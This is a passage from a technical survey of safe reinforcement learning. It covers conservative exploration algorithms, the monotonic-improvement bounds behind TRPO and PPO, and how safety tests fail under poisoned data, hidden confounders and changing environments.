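Suppose the baseline's score is 0.45 and α is 0.05, so the constraint requires 0.4275 per round. A pair with c = 0.5 has a guaranteed score of only 0.375, so choosing it could reduce the budget by 0.0525. Each round that includes the baseline item adds at least 0.0225 to the budget, so three such rounds are enough to offset the possible loss from one risky pair.

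When the budget runs out, an ordinary conservative bandit plays the baseline alone. Showing the baseline item against itself would teach the learner nothing, because each copy is equally likely to win. Deb and colleagues instead pair the baseline with whichever promising item would be most informative. This always satisfies the constraint, because only the better item in each pair counts toward it. Users can still see one poor item in every pair, so this protects them less than it may seem to.

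In simulations with 50 items per round and α = 0.05, the unconstrained learner's total score fell to 83.9% of the baseline's at one point and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 of 10,000 rounds. The conservative learner's score never dropped below 99.1%. Its regret was 1.39 times the unconstrained learner's, but always showing the baseline item would have led to 3.5 times the conservative learner's regret.

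These percentages are averages over 50 simulated problems, so they might not reveal a violation in a single problem. Deb and colleagues also tuned the width of the conservative learner's confidence intervals for low regret, which made the intervals 20 times narrower than the theory requires. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover these settings and that the safety they report is empirical.

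### When actions change the state

For continuing tasks such as managing a warehouse, Garcelon and colleagues adapted a standard algorithm called UCRL2, which runs one policy at a time for a stretch of many steps. Before each stretch, Conservative UCRL2 does the following:

1. Build the set of all environments that are consistent with the data so far.
2. Plan optimistically, by finding the policy with the highest average reward per step in any environment in the set.
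3. Evaluate that policy pessimistically, by calculating its lowest average reward in any environment in the set.
4. Add up the guaranteed rewards of all the policies run so far and of the proposed one, and compare the sum with what the constraint demands. Run the proposed policy if the sum is high enough, and the baseline if not.

The agent uses optimistic estimates to pick policies that may be excellent, including ones it knows little about. It runs them only if, by a pessimistic estimate, its total return would stay above the minimum set relative to the baseline. It also improves its model with data from the steps on which it follows the baseline.

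The sum in step 4 includes a deduction for each change of policy, because a new policy may start from a bad state and need time to recover. In the inventory problem, the baseline earns 0.565 a month. Suppose a new policy would run for 50 months with a guaranteed average of 0.45, and a bad starting state could lower its total by 2. Its guaranteed total is 50 × 0.45 − 2 = 20.5, but the constraint requires about 25.4 for those months at α = 0.1. The agent would have to follow the baseline for about 110 months before trying this policy, after allowing for the effect of the starting stock on the baseline's own total.

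The agent doesn't know in advance how long a stretch will last, because UCRL2 ends one when it has collected enough new data. Garcelon and colleagues therefore allow each stretch to be at most one step longer than the one before. The test assumes this maximum length if the policy might fall short.

The inventory experiment lasted 70,000 steps and was repeated 100 times at each of several values of α. The agent at first followed only the baseline, for longer when α was small. It then alternated between the baseline and new policies, and finally behaved like ordinary UCRL2. It never broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps at any value of α, while the unconstrained learner often did. There was little to gain in this problem, since the best policy earns only 0.603 a month. The agent here also re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data, which improves performance but isn't covered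 by the regret proof.

In a continuing task of T steps, the bound on the time spent following the baseline grows roughly as √T. Garcelon and colleagues prove that it grows only logarithmically when the task has separate episodes of fixed length. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies √T by 10 but the logarithm by only 1.5.

The logarithmic bound is still very loose. It grows with the fifth power of the episode length and the square of the number of states. For a task with 10 steps, 25 states, 4 actions and α = 0.1, with every reward at least 0.5 and a baseline 0.5 below the best policy, it comes to about nine billion episodes, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unstated constant. A user can see from the bound how the cautious phase scales with the task, but can't use it to predict how long that phase will last.

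The proof assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other, whereas ordinary UCRL2 needs only some policy that can. Conservative UCRL2 needs the stronger assumption because it must bound the reward its past policies earned, including the bad ones. Its regret bound depends on how long the slowest policy takes to get between states, which can be much longer than the fastest policy takes. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this dependence is unavoidable. They also assume that the user knows the baseline's average reward and how it depends on the starting state. They note that the agent can estimate these instead, but describe the resulting test as very pessimistic.

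### Meeting the threshold in every episode

When every episode has to meet the threshold, an agent can't use surplus return from earlier episodes to make up for a shortfall in a later one. StepMix, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, instead uses the small surplus available within each episode, following the baseline for part of the episode and an optimistic policy for the rest.

It first calculates a lower bound on the expected return for each possible switching point. Suppose an episode has three steps and the threshold is 0.54.

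| Steps that follow the baseline | Lower bound on expected return |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 |
| First two | 0.57 |
| First only | 0.45 |
| None | 0.20 |

Following the baseline for two steps is safe, but following it for only one might not be. The two options differ only at the second step, so StepMix chooses randomly between the baseline and the optimistic policy there. If it follows the optimistic policy with probability 0.25, the lower bound is 0.75 × 0.57 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.54, which equals the threshold. As data accumulate, the lower bounds rise and the agent switches earlier, until it can follow the optimistic policy from the start. If the agent has too little data for even the baseline's lower bound to reach the threshold, it runs the baseline anyway.

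A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses one policy at random for the whole episode. With the same numbers, it would run the optimistic policy in 15% of episodes and the baseline in the rest, since 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.54. So 15% of patients would get a policy that might be worth only 0.20, whereas StepMix spreads the risk over all patients.

For both algorithms, satisfying the constraint adds a term to the regret bound. If κ is the gap between the baseline's expected return and the threshold, this term grows as 1/κ² when κ is small, so halving the gap makes it about four times as large. With no gap, the bound is infinite. The added term is close to a lower bound that other researchers proved for the weaker, cumulative constraint. In earlier algorithms for general constraints on each episode, a factor of 1/κ multiplies the whole regret.

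Users often have recorded trajectories from a baseline but no exact description of it. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough trajectories, the agent can first learn a policy from them and use that policy as the baseline. The number of trajectories needed also grows as 1/κ².

Their experiments were small, with five states, five actions, three steps per episode and ten runs per setting. Neither algorithm broke the constraint, but an unconstrained learner broke it in early episodes. In an even smaller task, one of the earlier algorithms followed the baseline throughout and never explored.

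Other methods keep each episode or round safe by limiting when the agent explores or how far it strays from the baseline. Wendl and colleagues' agent can explore first and hand control to a safe policy partway through an episode. In *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, where actions are lists of numbers, the learner starts by adding small random changes to the baseline's actions. This works for quantities such as doses, which can vary slightly, but not for choices between unrelated treatments.

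### Exploring without a model of the environment

Conservative UCRL2 and StepMix count how often each action leads to each state, so they need a limited number of distinct states. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso et al., 2023) uses importance sampling instead of a model of these transitions. Its algorithm, COPTIMIST, estimates a policy's expected return from the trajectories of all the policies it has run so far. It proposes the policy with the highest upper bound on expected return, and runs it only if its lower bound and those of all the policies run so far add up to at least the required total.

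Each weight compares a trajectory's probability under the evaluated policy with its average probability under all the policies already run. If the evaluated policy was used in a quarter of past episodes, its weights can't exceed 4, because that policy accounts for a quarter of the average. This bound doesn't apply to a policy the agent has never run, so the guarantee assumes that all the policies under consideration overlap enough. Under that assumption, the return lost to caution grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

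In a small grid task, COPTIMIST and a conservative model-based algorithm both always met the constraint, but the model-based algorithm had lower regret. COPTIMIST also worked on a version of mountain car with continuous states and actions, where the model-based algorithm can't run. However, the margins from the theory were so wide that learning took more than 5,000 episodes, so Daoudi and colleagues capped them at a value they chose by hand. They saw no violations with the cap, but capping the margins removes the guarantee. The constraint was also loose, with α set to 0.5.

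### Neural network policies

COPTIMIST doesn't scale to large neural networks, because it has to search all the policies under consideration and multiply importance weights over long episodes. For large networks, Daoudi and colleagues keep the test and the fallback but let any standard algorithm propose the policy. A second set of networks learns to predict each policy's return from the stored data, and the spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty.

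The first test was on CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent used a network with a single layer of 64 units and computed confidence intervals with the bootstrap. The conservative agent stayed very close to the baseline at the start and still reached the maximum reward, while the ordinary agent fell far below the constraint early in training.

Experiments on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah, used five evaluation networks. The lower estimate was the networks' average prediction minus λ times the standard deviation of their predictions. λ was 5 for the cheetah but only 1 for the hopper, which needed more exploration to learn. With α = 0.2, the agent met the constraint "most of the time". Meeting it all the time required an additional safety margin because the networks tended to overestimate returns.

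These experiments are weak evidence for safety. Each had only three runs, and the lower estimate for the robots has no stated confidence level. Five networks trained on overlapping data can also make the same error, and then the spread is small and a bad policy passes the test. The baselines were partly trained versions of the same kind of agent, which Daoudi and colleagues say supplied useful data and made learning easier. A hand-written controller might not help as much.

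Deb and colleagues' second algorithm has a guarantee that could in principle cover neural networks. It can use any model that predicts which of two items a user will prefer, and it limits exploration according to how far the model's total prediction error could exceed that of the best function in its class. Whoever runs the algorithm must know a bound on this excess error in advance, and the class must contain the true preference function. In their simulations, the class contained only 64 functions, including the correct one. With α = 0.02, the learner's average total score never fell below the baseline's, but its regret was 2.69 times that of the unconstrained learner.

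## Do methods that limit each policy update guarantee improvement?

The exploration methods described so far run the baseline whenever a proposed policy's lower bound is too low. Other methods have no fallback and change the policy a little at a time, on the principle that a small enough change can't make it worse. If no update lowers expected return, the method has a property called monotonic improvement. When training starts from the baseline, this property ensures that every later policy is at least as good as the baseline, which is a stricter requirement than a cumulative constraint.

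Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't guarantee that each update improves the policy. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) note in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that expected return tends to go up and down during training, even when the final policy is good. Monotonic improvement can be proved for algorithms that take tiny steps, but the popular algorithms take larger steps that the proof doesn't cover.

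### The performance-difference identity

The proofs start from the advantage of an action, A(s, a). This is the change in expected return if the agent takes action a once in state s and otherwise follows its current policy π. Averaged over π's own choices in a state, the advantage is zero. For any other policy π′,

J(π′) = J(π) + E[ A(s₁, a₁) + γA(s₂, a₂) + γ²A(s₃, a₃) + … ],

where the average is over episodes that π′ generates. To see why, let V(s) be π's expected return from state s. Each advantage is the expected value of the reward plus γV(next state) − V(current state). When we add these up with their discounts, the V terms cancel in pairs, leaving the return of π′ minus V(s₁), and V(s₁) averages J(π).

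If π′ has a non-negative expected advantage in every state, it is at least as good as π, however different the two policies are. An algorithm that knows the advantages exactly and stores a separate choice for each state can always find such a policy. A neural network can't adjust each state separately, so a change that helps in common states may hurt in others. Whether π′ is better than π then depends on how often π′ visits each state, which nobody knows before running it.

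### Why a small enough step is safe

The usual solution is to average the advantages of the actions π′ would take over the states that π visits, for which there are data. This gives the estimated return, L(π′), which is wrong to the extent that the two policies visit different states.

Suppose that in every state we can pair the two policies' random choices so that they differ with probability at most q, and let ε be the largest advantage in absolute value. By step t, the probability that their choices have already differed is at most (t − 1)q. The expected advantage of π′ in any state is at most 2qε in absolute value, because it would be zero if the policies always agreed. Using the old policy's states instead of those of π′ therefore changes the term for step t by at most 2 × (t − 1)q × 2qε. The discounted sum of these errors is at most 4εγq²/(1 − γ)².

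The estimated gain is at most proportional to q, but the possible error is proportional to q². So if a direction of change has a positive estimated gain, a small enough step in that direction must improve the policy.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved this for any pair of policies that choose actions at random. They then replaced q² with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never smaller. This is the average, over the old policy's choices, of the logarithm of an action's old probability divided by its new one. The bound becomes

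J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × (largest divergence in any state), where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side can keep the old policy, for which the divergence is zero and the right-hand side equals J(π). The maximum is therefore at least J(π), and so is the new policy's expected return.

### How small the steps have to be

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) introduced the first algorithm of this kind, conservative policy iteration. It finds a greedy policy, which takes the actions that look best, and mixes it into the old policy with a small weight m. The penalty is 2εγm²/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the greedy policy's expected advantage.

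Suppose γ = 0.99, ε = 1, and the greedy policy has an average advantage of 0.1 per step in the states the old policy visits. The estimated gain is 10m and the penalty is 19,800m². The guaranteed gain is the difference between them, which is largest when m is about 0.00025, so the new policy follows the greedy one about once in 4,000 decisions. The guaranteed gain is then about 0.0013, compared with an estimated gain of 10 for a complete switch.

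Thomas and colleagues tested conservative policy iteration on their gridworld in 2015 and found that it needed more trajectories than their plots covered to change the policy even once. They add that its developers meant the analysis to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to guarantee safety in practice.

The bound of Schulman and colleagues does not allow larger steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600. If a new policy has an estimated gain of 0.1, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the divergence is below 0.1/39,600, or about 2.5 millionths, in every state. Their experiments used a limit of 0.01, about 4,000 times as large. The last column of the table shows how far a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability could move.

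| Largest divergence | Penalty | A 50% probability can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000025 | 0.1 | 50.1% |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 50.7% |
| 0.01 | 396 | 57% |

When no advantage exceeds 1 in absolute value, the performance-difference identity limits the loss from any change of policy to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The penalty of 396 is larger than this limit, so the bound doesn't exclude even the worst possible loss. A sharper inequality between q and the divergence would halve C, but the penalty would still be 198.

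### What trust-region methods and PPO keep

Schulman and colleagues found the steps in their theory "prohibitively small", so their practical algorithm, TRPO, departs from it. TRPO drops the penalty and maximises the estimated return subject to a fixed limit, called a trust region, on the divergence. It limits the average divergence over states instead of the largest, and it ignores errors in the estimated advantages.

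A policy update can have a small average divergence even if it greatly changes behavior in a rare state. Suppose one insulin decision in 1,000 concerns a patient with a fever. If a new policy had a divergence of 10 in those decisions and changed nothing else, its average divergence would be only 0.01. Yet if the old policy always gave the same dose during a fever, the new one could give that dose as rarely as once in 22,000 fever decisions. Schulman and colleagues compared limits on average and maximum divergence on an easy pole-balancing task. They found that the stricter maximum limit made learning somewhat slower, but they did not compare harm in rare states.

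*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later derived bounds that use the average divergence. Both show that TRPO's limit caps how much return an update can lose but doesn't guarantee an improvement. If the average divergence is at most d, the loss is at most γε√(2d)/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state. With d = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this cap is about 1,400, again far more than the 100 that any policy could lose.

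TRPO has performed well in experiments. It learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits for simulated robots, and Schulman and colleagues report that it "tends to give monotonic improvement". However, their learning curves for these tasks average five runs, so gains in some runs can hide a drop in another.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), is a simpler method designed to emulate TRPO's monotonic improvement. For each recorded action, it computes the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. Raising the probability of a good action improves PPO's objective only until the ratio reaches a set value, such as 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so its gradient for that action neither raises nor lowers the probability. Because all states share the network's parameters, training on other states can push the ratio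 well past 1.2. *Mirror Learning* (2022) concludes that PPO fails to constrain the size of the update, whether measured by divergence or by these ratios.

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) adds a penalty that pulls the policy back once it leaves the trust region, but its proof of monotonic improvement still requires the largest divergence over all states. In current work on training with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from a bound that uses the largest divergence over all prompts, then replaces that maximum with an average over the current batch. Nothing then directly limits how much the policy changes on prompts outside the batch.

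These methods still rely on the idea that smaller changes are less risky, but they no longer guarantee improvement. Papini and colleagues write that TRPO "cannot be considered safe", and they regard PPO as even further from its origins in safe learning. A user who wants both fast learning and a guarantee could test the policy that TRPO or PPO produces before releasing it, as Daedalus does with its candidates.

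### Allowing for errors in the estimates

Even with the full penalty, the bound guarantees improvement only if the advantages are exact. Suppose the advantage of a higher dose is estimated at 0.05 from a handful of records, but its true advantage is -0.02 wherever the policy might use it. Every step towards that dose then lowers expected return. Smaller steps reduce the loss from each update, but the losses can still add up to a large one over many updates. To guarantee improvement in practice, a method has to limit the estimation error as well as the size of each step.

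In 2013, Matteo Pirotta and others refined conservative policy iteration into safe policy iteration. At each update, the algorithm calculates a lower bound on the improvement for different mixing weights and uses the weight with the highest bound. If no weight guarantees a gain, it stops. A later paper, *Safe Policy Iteration*, explains why mixing helps when values are approximate. Similar policies visit similar states, so what the algorithm has learned about the old policy is still informative about the new one. But *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that neither algorithm has a version that guarantees improvement at each step under function approximation, which includes neural networks.

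Safe policy gradients choose both the step size and the number of episodes. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy's numerical parameters in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Papini and colleagues prove that, for certain common types of policy, the slope of J can't change faster than a known rate, L. If the slope is g and the algorithm knows it exactly, moving the parameters by h times the slope gains at least

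hg² − h²Lg²/2.

The guaranteed gain is largest when the step size h is 1/L, where it equals g²/(2L). In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the slope from episodes, so it halves the step to 1/(2L). Before each update, it collects episodes until, with the chosen confidence, the error in the estimate is at most half the estimated slope ĝ. The guaranteed gain is then ĝ²/(8L). To cover all of training, the algorithm can allow update k a failure probability of δ/(k(k + 1)), the same schedule that works for repeated safety tests.

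Updates need the most episodes near the best policy, where the slope approaches zero. The number of episodes per update is proportional to 1/ĝ², so it quadruples each time the slope halves. The journal version, by Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), includes a control task with a single parameter, ten steps per episode and L of about 200. By the paper's formulas, an update where the slope is 1 needs about 4 million episodes, even if δ = 0.05 applies to that update alone. An update where the slope is 0.1 needs about 390 million, and its guaranteed gain is about six millionths.

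That task tests the guarantee well because Papini and colleagues could calculate each policy's expected return exactly instead of estimating it. Over five runs with δ = 0.05, expected return rose monotonically. Their method also learned faster than an earlier algorithm of the same kind, mostly because its steps were often more than 100 times larger.

For a pole-balancing task, Papini and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that expected return could fall somewhat below the best level reached so far. In the setting they examine most closely, the limit was 90% of that level, and the policy's performance never fell below it. An ordinary policy gradient method with the same step size, but only 100 episodes per update and no guarantee, had no significant drops either. They take this as a sign that their settings were still too cautious. It also means the experiment can't show that the extra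 episodes prevented any harm.

A user who only needs to stay above the baseline could relax the requirement further. An update may then give up some earlier gains, so it needs less proof. Papini and colleagues show that their algorithm can handle this constraint, but they worked out the constants only for simple policies with fixed features and leave deep networks that learn their own features to future work.

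### Improvement through a learned model

*Deep SPI* tries to extend the guarantee to large problems such as video games. Its agent learns a world model, which converts images into a compact internal state and predicts the next internal state and the reward. A policy may have a high predicted return only because it visits states where the agent has little data. In one example from the paper, the model predicts a reward of 20 in a region where every true reward is negative.

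The paper's main theorem limits the damage such errors can do. If J_M is expected return in the model, then

J(new) − J(old) ≥ J_M(new) − J_M(old) − ζ,

ζ = H × (e_R/γ + K × e_P) × [ 1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) ].

H is the average episode length under the old policy, K limits how sharply values can vary between nearby internal states, and D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises any action's probability. The model's errors in predicting rewards and next states, e_R and e_P, are averages over the situations the old policy encounters, so the agent doesn't need many records of every state and action.

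The theorem assumes that every episode eventually ends, that the conversion from images to internal states stays fixed during the update, and that nearby internal states lead to similar rewards and next states. It also requires D to be below 1/γ, so with γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value.

The model must also be extremely accurate. Suppose γ = 0.99, D = 1.005 and an average episode lasts 1,000 steps. Even if the model predicts the next state perfectly, its average error in predicted reward must be less than about a third of a millionth to keep ζ below 0.1.

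A separate theorem in the paper covers finite problems with exact advantages, where the algorithm can choose the best permitted policy change in each state separately. In that setting, expected return never falls and converges to the best possible value.

The practical algorithm is a modified PPO that subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantages. Like PPO, it discourages large changes in the ratios but doesn't strictly prevent them. The Atari experiments use the default settings of CleanRL, a library of standard implementations, for everything except data collection. Those defaults set γ to 0.99 and clip the ratio only when it reaches 1.1, an increase about ten times as large as the theorem allows. Each update also uses only 1,024 steps of play, so the advantages are estimates.

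On 57 Atari games with added randomness, the algorithm had higher aggregate scores than PPO and a version of PPO with an unconstrained world model. It also predicted the next state more accurately. In a small maze built so that two similar-looking situations need different actions, PPO treated them as the same and reached a return of about 4.8. The new algorithm learned to distinguish them and reached about 8.

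These results are evidence of good average performance, but they don't test the guarantee. The paper describes the algorithm as retaining theoretical guarantees, but it reports scores and model errors, not how often an update lowered expected return. Measuring that would require saving the policy before and after each update and running both for enough episodes to detect a drop. The theorem applies most directly to a variant that trains its policy on trajectories generated by the model. That variant made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the comparison methods.

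## What happens to the guarantee when its assumptions fail?

The guarantee that a safety test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. When a failed assumption makes the lower bound too high, bad policies can pass far more often than δ allows. A bound that is too low is less harmful, because it only causes the user to miss some improvements.

The table lists the main assumptions behind a bound that uses importance sampling, except for two that earlier sections covered: that the reward measures what people care about, and that the search did not use the test data.

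| Assumption | When the bound is too high | How a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The environment stays the same | The new policy's return is falling | Recent records differ from older ones |
| All trajectories are genuine | False records favour the new policy | A few records dominate the estimate |
| Trajectories are independent | Many records share the same good luck | Records from one patient or day resemble each other |
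| The behaviour policy's action probabilities are correct | They are too small for actions the new policy prefers | The average importance weight isn't close to 1 |
| Nothing unrecorded affects both actions and outcomes | Patients who would do well anyway got the new policy's preferred actions | A randomised trial disagrees with the records |

All of these failures except dependence can also consistently push the bound down. Dependence leaves the estimate correct on average but makes the margin too narrow. Suppose 600 daily records come from 60 patients, ten days each, and each patient's days are almost identical. Hoeffding's margin at δ = 0.05 should then be about 0.16, as for 60 independent records, rather than the 0.05 for 600.

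Small errors in the action probabilities can matter a lot. In the earlier insulin example, the baseline gives a high dose 20% of the time, the new policy does so 80% of the time, and the new policy's expected return is 0.66. If the user believes the baseline's figure is 18%, the estimate rises to 0.72, and if they believe it is 22%, the estimate falls to 0.61. The weights should average about 1 if the probabilities are correct, so their average can reveal an error. With the 18% figure, they average 1.08 for one decision and 2.2 for ten such decisions in a row. This check fails if the user estimated the probabilities by counting actions in the same records, because the weights then average 1 automatically. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, warn that estimated probabilities may bias the bound and lead to more violations.

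### False trajectories

Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, studied how many false trajectories it takes for a bad policy to pass a safety test. They considered the worst case, in which someone who knows how the test works adds the false trajectories that raise the bound the most. Most errors in real data aren't malicious, but a test that withstands the worst case also withstands misread doctors' notes or a morning of data from a badly configured insulin pump.

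They used a nine-square gridworld and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment. In each, they picked a baseline policy and a worse one that the test should reject, and estimated their expected returns from 10,000 runs. They generated 1,500 genuine trajectories from the baseline, added false ones, and computed Hoeffding's lower bound for the worse policy. The results are averages over 750 trials.

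| Task | Baseline's return | Worse policy's return | False trajectories needed, weighted importance sampling | False trajectories needed, ordinary importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.797 | 0.728 | 1 | 49 |
| Diabetes | 0.218 | 0.145 | 1 | 49 |

The 49 false trajectories make up 3.2% of the enlarged dataset. Once the average bound crossed the baseline's return, the test went from almost never accepting the worse policy to almost always accepting it.

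Ordinary importance sampling is not really more robust here, because its bound started far below zero and the test would have rejected good policies too. Ozisik and Thomas explain that the weighted version estimates returns more accurately, so a small change is enough to reverse the conclusion. The number of false trajectories needed with the ordinary version is 49 in both tasks because Hoeffding's margin and the most that a false trajectory can add to the total are both proportional to the largest possible weight, which therefore cancels. With 1,500 genuine trajectories and δ = 0.05, it takes 49 false ones to overcome the margin.

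To compare tests, Ozisik and Thomas define a security constant, written s here. A test is secure with constant s against k false trajectories if, after raising the threshold from J₀ to J₀ + s, it still passes a policy worse than the baseline with probability below δ. A smaller s means a more robust test. For ordinary importance sampling with n genuine trajectories and a largest possible weight W, they prove that the test is secure with

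s = W × [ √(ln(1/δ)/2n) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)) + k/(n + k) ].

With n = 1,500, k = 1 and δ = 0.05, the term in brackets is about 0.00068, so s is about 0.68 if the largest weight is 1,000. With weighted importance sampling, s can be slightly above 1 even when k = 1, because one trajectory with a huge weight can dominate the average. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so an s above 1 could make the worst policy look like the best.

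Panacea, the proposed defence, caps the importance weights. The user chooses s and a limit on k, the number of false trajectories, and the algorithm replaces W with the largest cap that keeps the constant at s. For s = 0.1 and 1,500 genuine trajectories, the cap is about 148 if there may be one false trajectory, but only about 3 if there may be 50.

With ordinary importance sampling and s = 0.1, the worse policy's average bound never reached the baseline's return in either task, even with about 150 false trajectories. With weighted importance sampling and s = 0.01, the bound reached the baseline's return after 65 false trajectories instead of one in the diabetes task, and never reached it in the gridworld. A lenient setting such as s = 1 gives little protection, since a single false trajectory was again enough in the diabetes task.

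The protection makes it harder for a new policy to replace the baseline. Under the definition, a user who wants the original guarantee has to raise the threshold by s. With s = 0.1, a new policy must be at least 0.1 better than the baseline to have much chance of passing. A low cap also lowers the bound, so the algorithm keeps the baseline more often.

The user must also know an upper limit on the number of false trajectories. In the experiments, Panacea received the exact number. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates from data-processing systems, but a NeurIPS reviewer doubted that users in every field could supply a realistic limit. Another reviewer asked about attacks on the search for a candidate, and about methods without a safety test, such as SPIBB, which the reviewer guessed "are not robust at all". That seems plausible, since SPIBB can change its policy based on ten records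 when its threshold is ten.

Later work protects the training step. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) add random noise during training so that no small group of trajectories can greatly change the resulting policy. They use the amount of noise to calculate how far expected return could fall if someone altered a given number of trajectories. In the Atari game Freeway, they could guarantee a drop of less than 50% with up to 7.17% of trajectories altered, compared with 0.008% for an earlier method. With one learning algorithm, the noise lowered the average score on unaltered data from 20.1 to between 16.0 and 16.9.

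A drop in return of up to half would usually take a policy below its baseline, so this guarantee is much weaker than a safety test's. The calculation also starts from the return of the policy trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues estimated that return by playing 500 games, but a hospital can't test a policy this way before release.

Ozisik and Thomas point out that a user who doesn't know how the environment works can't reliably tell a made-up trajectory from a rare event. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) describes the same difficulty in telling corrupted rewards from genuine ones when genuine rewards are sometimes extreme.

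### Hidden causes

Genuine records can also mislead if doctors base decisions on something they don't record that also affects how patients do. Differences that existed between patients before treatment then look like effects of the treatment. Statisticians call this unobserved confounding. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sepsis patients whose undiagnosed heart failure delays their antibiotics and also makes them more likely to die.

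They use a toy problem to show how large the error can get. In medical terms, suppose half the patients are strong and have a return of 1, the other half are weak and have a return of 0, and treatment makes no difference. At each decision, doctors give strong patients a high dose two-thirds of the time and weak patients one-third of the time, but don't record who is strong. Every policy has an expected return of 0.5, but even with unlimited data, importance sampling estimates the return of always giving high doses as follows.

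| Decisions per episode | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

More records would narrow the confidence interval but not correct the error in the estimate. If doctors had instead given high doses mainly to weak patients, the estimate would be too low.

Researchers can't tell from the records how strong the hidden cause is, so they assume a limit on its strength and calculate the worst case. Namkoong and colleagues use a limit Γ on how much the hidden cause can multiply the odds of one action against another. In the toy problem, the odds of a high dose are 2 to 1 for strong patients and 1 to 2 for weak ones, so Γ is 4. If returns are non-negative and the hidden cause affects only one decision, dividing the estimated return by Γ gives a valid lower bound on the true return, apart from sampling error. With an estimate of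 0.75, this bound is above a threshold of 0.60 only if Γ is below 1.25. If the hidden cause affects each of ten decisions, the same argument divides by Γ ten times, and the bound is above the threshold only if Γ is below about 1.02.

Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter bound for cases where a hidden factor affects one known decision. They tested it on simulated sepsis patients, where the factor affected only the first decision about antibiotics and the true value of Γ was 5. The tighter bound showed that antibiotics were better for Γ up to 5.6, while the simple bound showed this only up to 1.75. A doctor can't look up the true value, but can judge whether a hidden factor with a Γ of 5.6 is plausible.

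Hidden factors that affect every decision are harder to handle. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes bounds for tasks that never end, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) does so for finite episodes in which the hidden factor is drawn afresh each period. Requiring a fresh draw each period excludes factors such as a patient's underlying strength, which persists from one decision to the next.

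Recent work has improved the bounds for single decisions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning the policy with the best worst-case outcome under a similar limit. In simulations with weak confounding, standard methods did slightly better than the new method, gaining about 1.3 over random treatment compared with 1.12. With strong confounding, they gained only 0.07, compared with 0.66 for the new method. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also maximises either the worst-case outcome or the worst-case improvement.

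Hess and colleagues add a guarantee of improvement over a baseline, but it requires a lot of data. With outcomes between 0 and 1, Γ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the allowance for sampling error is at least 0.95 with 10,000 patients, and at least 0.095 with a million. Their bound also compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case, the overly strict comparison that Petrik and colleagues objected to. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by using its doctors' current practice as the baseline, since the average return in their records estimates the baseline's return without weights.

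### Environments that change

Even a perfect estimate of a policy's past performance may not predict its future performance, because the environment can change. For example, a patient's sensitivity to insulin can change, and so can customers' tastes. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data can't give a bound on future return, so any guarantee has to assume something about how the environment changes.

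Limiting how fast the transition probabilities can change isn't enough in practice. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how much a policy's expected return can change from one episode to the next under such a limit. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities per episode could move expected return by up to 0.38, on a scale from −20 to 20. After 50 episodes, the change could reach 19.

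They therefore make an assumption about performance directly. Each policy's expected return must follow a smooth curve over time, built from a fixed set of simple curves such as sine waves. The agent's own actions must not cause the drift, and there can be no sudden jumps. Their algorithm, SPIN, keeps the usual split between search and test data but tests a forecast:

1. Use importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned in each past episode, and do the same for the baseline.
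2. Fit a curve to each series and extend it to the future episode of interest.
3. Randomly flip the signs of the errors around each curve and refit, many times over, to see how much the forecast could vary.
4. Accept the candidate only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the baseline's forecast.

SPIN's threshold is the baseline's return, which changes with the environment. If winter lowers every policy's return by 0.1, SPIN would accept a candidate that falls below a fixed J₀ but still does better than the baseline.

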